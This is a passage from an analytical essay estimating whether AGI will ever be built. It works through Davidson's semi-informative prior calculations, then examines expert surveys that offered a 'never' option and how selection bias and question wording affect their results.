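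Transformations of society are much rarer. Davidson counts only two in the past 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That would suggest a chance of about 1 in 5,000 a year, but technology now advances far faster than it did for most of that time, and allowing for this raises the chance to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40 a year. AGI can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind, and the table uses the lower figure, 1 in 130, as its limit. The technologies of 2020 are a reason for caution, because if we gave every ambitious project a high chance of success, we would predict many more breakthroughs than actually happen.

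Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best guess. But Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

### From decades to millennia

Davidson's main forecasts stop at 2100, but the formula works for any period. After N failures, the chance that the next year also fails is

1 − 1/(m + N) = (m + N − 1)/(m + N)

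The chance that the following year fails too is (m + N)/(m + N + 1), and so on. When we multiply T of these fractions together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

P(no AGI in the next T years) = (m + N − 1)/(m + N + T − 1)

and therefore

P(AGI within T years) = T/(m + N + T − 1)

With m = 300, N = 70 and T = 1,000, this is 1,000/1,369, or 73%.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 5,000 years |
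| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100 | 37% | 86% | 97% |
| 1/300 | 21% | 73% | 93% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 48% | 82% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 25% | 62% |

The choice of first-trial probability matters much less over long periods. The top row's estimate is about twelve times the bottom row's for the next century, but only about 1.6 times for the next 5,000 years.

Davidson counts a year as a trial only if people make a sustained effort in it, so years of civilisation without AI research don't count. If a civilisation banned AI research for good after another 200 years, it would get only 200 more trials, and with m = 300 its chance of AGI would be 35%. The table therefore estimates the chance that continued effort would succeed. A forecast of whether AGI will ever be developed also has to account for the chance that people give up or forbid the attempt.

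### Why the rule can't answer "never"

As T increases, T/(m + N + T − 1) approaches 1, whatever the value of m. So the rule implies that people who keep trying are certain to build AGI eventually. The yearly chance falls with every failure, but too slowly to prevent this, because the sum 1/370 + 1/371 + 1/372 + … grows without limit. If the chance halved every century instead, the sum would be finite.

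The certainty comes from the rule's assumption that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, and that this chance is above zero. Any such chance, however small, is enough if people keep trying for long enough. As Davidson notes, Laplace's rule would make the same predictions about building a ladder to the moon.

The solution is to reserve some probability, r, for the possibility that no amount of research would produce AGI. Every failure then makes that possibility a little more likely. By Bayes' theorem, after N failures the reserve becomes

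r / (r + (1 − r) × (m − 1)/(m + N − 1))

With r = 10%, m = 300 and N = 70, the last fraction is 299/369, or 81%, and the reserve grows to about 12%.

The chance of AGI within 5,000 years is 88% × 93%, or about 82%, and it can't exceed 88% however long the period. Of the 18% chance of failure, 12 percentage points come from the reserve for AGI being unattainable and six from people needing more than 5,000 years. Over a long enough future, the reserve therefore matters more than the rest of the calculation. Davidson chose it by intuition, using 10% for the central estimate and 20% for the low one. A starting reserve of 20% would now be about 24%, capping the eventual probability at 76%.

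Seventy years of failure are weak evidence about whether AGI is attainable, unless we expected quick success. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, the same 10% reserve for "never" would have grown to 89% by now. With m = 300, the reserve would reach 67% only after about 5,000 more years of failed research.

The size of the reserve therefore has to come from other arguments, such as Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system like the brain, and should also allow for obstacles nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers compared AI to David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel's theorem. Kuipers didn't think the theorem itself prevents AI, but saw it as an example of an unexpected barrier. His remark is in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, which collects comments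 from participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### What counts as another try?

The calculation so far gives a year of research in the distant future the same chance of success as a year of research now, if the difficulty is the same. But research often has diminishing returns. To allow for this, Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years AI researchers have ever worked. Such increases come often while the field is growing quickly, but each increase takes longer than the last once the number of researchers levels off.

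This makes a large difference over long periods. Davidson assumed that the number of researchers grows until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI takes more than 5,000 years, counting from 1956, is then 52% if the number grows by 4.3% a year and 32% if it grows by 12.9%, compared with 6% in the simple version with m = 300. Under either growth rate, if nobody had built AGI by about 2100, the chance of anyone building it in the remaining 4,850 years or so would be about one in five.

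This is the best statistical reason to doubt that a long future makes AGI nearly certain. But it probably goes too far, because it counts only the work of AI researchers and, as Bostrom points out, progress in one field makes progress in others easier. A researcher in the year 4000 might have far better computers and a much better understanding of the brain, even if the number of AI researchers hadn't changed for two thousand years. The simple version may still put the chance of AGI too high, since it assumes that researchers can work for thousands of years without running out of promising ideas.

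AGI might also need several separate breakthroughs. If five were still missing, and each independently had a 93% chance of arriving within 5,000 years, the chance of getting all five would be only 70%. Davidson argues against simply multiplying the chances, because past projects such as nuclear power also needed several breakthroughs, and the first-trial probability already reflects that. For the chance of completing all five in the first century to stay at 25%, each must have a first-trial probability of about 1/30. The chance of getting all five in the next 5,000 years is then about 91%, even if none of them has happened yet.

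Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson considers a range of values reasonable, and the tables above use the highest. With the lowest value and m = 300, the chance of AGI within 1,000 years is 58% instead of 73%, and the chance within 5,000 years is 80% instead of 93%.

Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI can do. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much research people were doing and that AGI hadn't arrived. His central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, after allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible. Someone who has seen AI prove famous conjectures should treat that figure as a starting point.

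### Surveys with a "never" option

Experts can consider the evidence that Davidson left out. Surveys usually ask them when AGI will arrive, but a few have also let them answer "never".

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford polled people at its conference on machine intelligence. It asked by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies. Two implied that such machines were impossible, and three put the eventual probability between 50% and 90%. The other 30 gave dates, and the latest date for a 90% chance was the year 10,000.

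If 30 people were between 90% and 100%, three were between 50% and 90%, and two were at zero, the group's average eventual probability was between 81% and 93%. This range describes a small group who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt".

Müller and Bostrom put similar questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. For each probability, people could choose a year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date.

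It would be easy to conclude that 16.5% of these experts thought high-level machine intelligence would never exist. But ticking "never" for the 90% date means only that the probability never reaches 90%. Someone who thought there was an 85% chance of HLMI by 2060, and no chance after that, should have ticked it. If everyone who didn't tick "never" gave a year, and everyone answered consistently, the replies divide like this:

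| Eventual probability of HLMI | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 2 |
| At least 10% but below 50% | 5 |
| At least 50% but below 90% | 21 |
| 90% or more | 142 |

The average was then between 82% and 96%, close to the range from the smaller poll. Some of the 28 may have expected the probability to reach 90% after the year 5000, but the form didn't allow that answer.

Answers to an earlier question cast some doubt on these figures. It asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date. Some sceptics may have left the dates blank, or people may have misread one of the questions. If many of the 30 really thought HLMI was impossible, the true average was lower.

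Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their published averages. Their median year for a 90% chance, 2075, therefore reflects only people who thought the probability would ever reach 90%.

J. Mark Bishop said he would answer "never" because he couldn't imagine an algorithm having general understanding. He thought machines might match experts in narrow fields, but would need that understanding to combine the skills. Another respondent, Tom Ziemke, complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed in HLMI. He wanted an option for those who merely doubted that anyone would achieve it.

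### When four in ten chose "never"

A much larger share of experts answered "never" at AI@50, a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting. According to Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% chose "never" and 41% chose "more than 50 years".

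The 41% is the share of people who chose "never", not the probability the group gave it. Each person had to choose one answer, so someone 55% confident that it would never happen counted the same as someone who was certain. "Every other aspect" of intelligence might also include consciousness, which AGI doesn't require.

The answers depended heavily on the wording. On the same day, the organisers asked when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 14% of 110 people answered "never". When they asked about the brain's basic operations instead of its architecture, 21% of 89 people answered "never".

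### The 2023 survey can't show "never"

The biggest survey of AI researchers is much less useful for this question than its size suggests. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people in October 2023. They summarised each person's forecast by fitting a gamma distribution to three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the resulting curves.

Like Laplace's rule, this method assumes eventual success, because every curve in this family rises to 100% given enough time. Suppose a sceptic gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 8% within 20 and 10% within 40, because they think it is probably impossible. The fitted curve will pass near those points and then keep rising towards 100% over the following centuries. The average curve would therefore also approach 100%, even if many respondents thought HLMI would never exist.

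The questions had a similar limitation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that half of the people asked about HLMI gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. A researcher who gave 60% for 40 years ahead might have thought the eventual probability was 61% or 99%.

The survey does provide a lower bound, since its combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, but even this bound depends on the wording. The forecast reached 50% after 34 years when respondents gave probabilities for set years, but after only 17 when they gave years for set probabilities.

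### An 80% chance by 2100

The most recent large survey gives a higher lower bound. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026, in which the institute asked a panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among the experts and also among the superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events.

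The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale, at up to five times the cost of human labour. This definition has stricter requirements for skill and availability than the one used here, but a more lenient one for cost.

People who give 80% by 2100 should put the eventual probability higher, unless they think AGI becomes impossible to build at the end of the century. If AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expects a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining these medians very roughly gives a 20% chance overall that it arrives between 2065 and 2100. It would be odd to think there was a 20% chance in those 35 years but almost none in the next few thousand. Some of the 20% probability that AGI doesn't arrive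 by 2100 must therefore be for AGI that arrives later. If half of it is, the eventual probability is about 90%.

However, the panel was forecasting its own future verdict, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. Panellists might expect to keep arguing about the definition after a suitable machine exists, or to declare AGI too early. In 2025 the institute had asked what share of panellists would say that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario, and then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the wording after critics objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The AGI question asks for a probability, so it avoids that mistake.

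### Who answers

People who think AGI is impossible are less likely to attend a conference about building it. At the conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, 65% of participants replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited AI researchers and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Their forecasts were only slightly earlier than those of the most-cited researchers, with a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance, compared with 2050. But Müller and Bostrom didn't report the "never" answers separately for each group, so we can't tell whether enthusiasm for AGI affected those answers.

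Volunteer forecasters can be even less typical. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Most participants with AI experience had five years or less. Such a group could hardly give "never" a high probability, whatever the evidence.

Selection bias seems less serious in the 2023 survey, although only 15% of those contacted took part. Grace and colleagues offered payment, revealed little about the subject in advance, and found no sign of a large bias in who replied. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not dominate the sample, but most answers came from people who had not thought about the question in depth.

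### How good are experts at this?

Experts have been badly wrong about dates in both directions. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and 17% of the answers put adult human-level machine intelligence 20 years away. It had not arrived by 1992, or even decades later.

More recent forecasts have often been too cautious. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. By late 2026, AI had helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast from the 2026 expert panel was that, by the end of the year, AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, testers reported a model that managed tasks of 3.1 hours.

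Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This shift raises the lower bounds on the eventual probability, though people who read the same news may all be overreacting to it.

Experts' mistakes about when AGI might arrive hardly matter over five thousand years. It would be more worrying if they shared a mistaken belief about whether AGI is attainable at all, and they could do so while still forecasting next year's software accurately.
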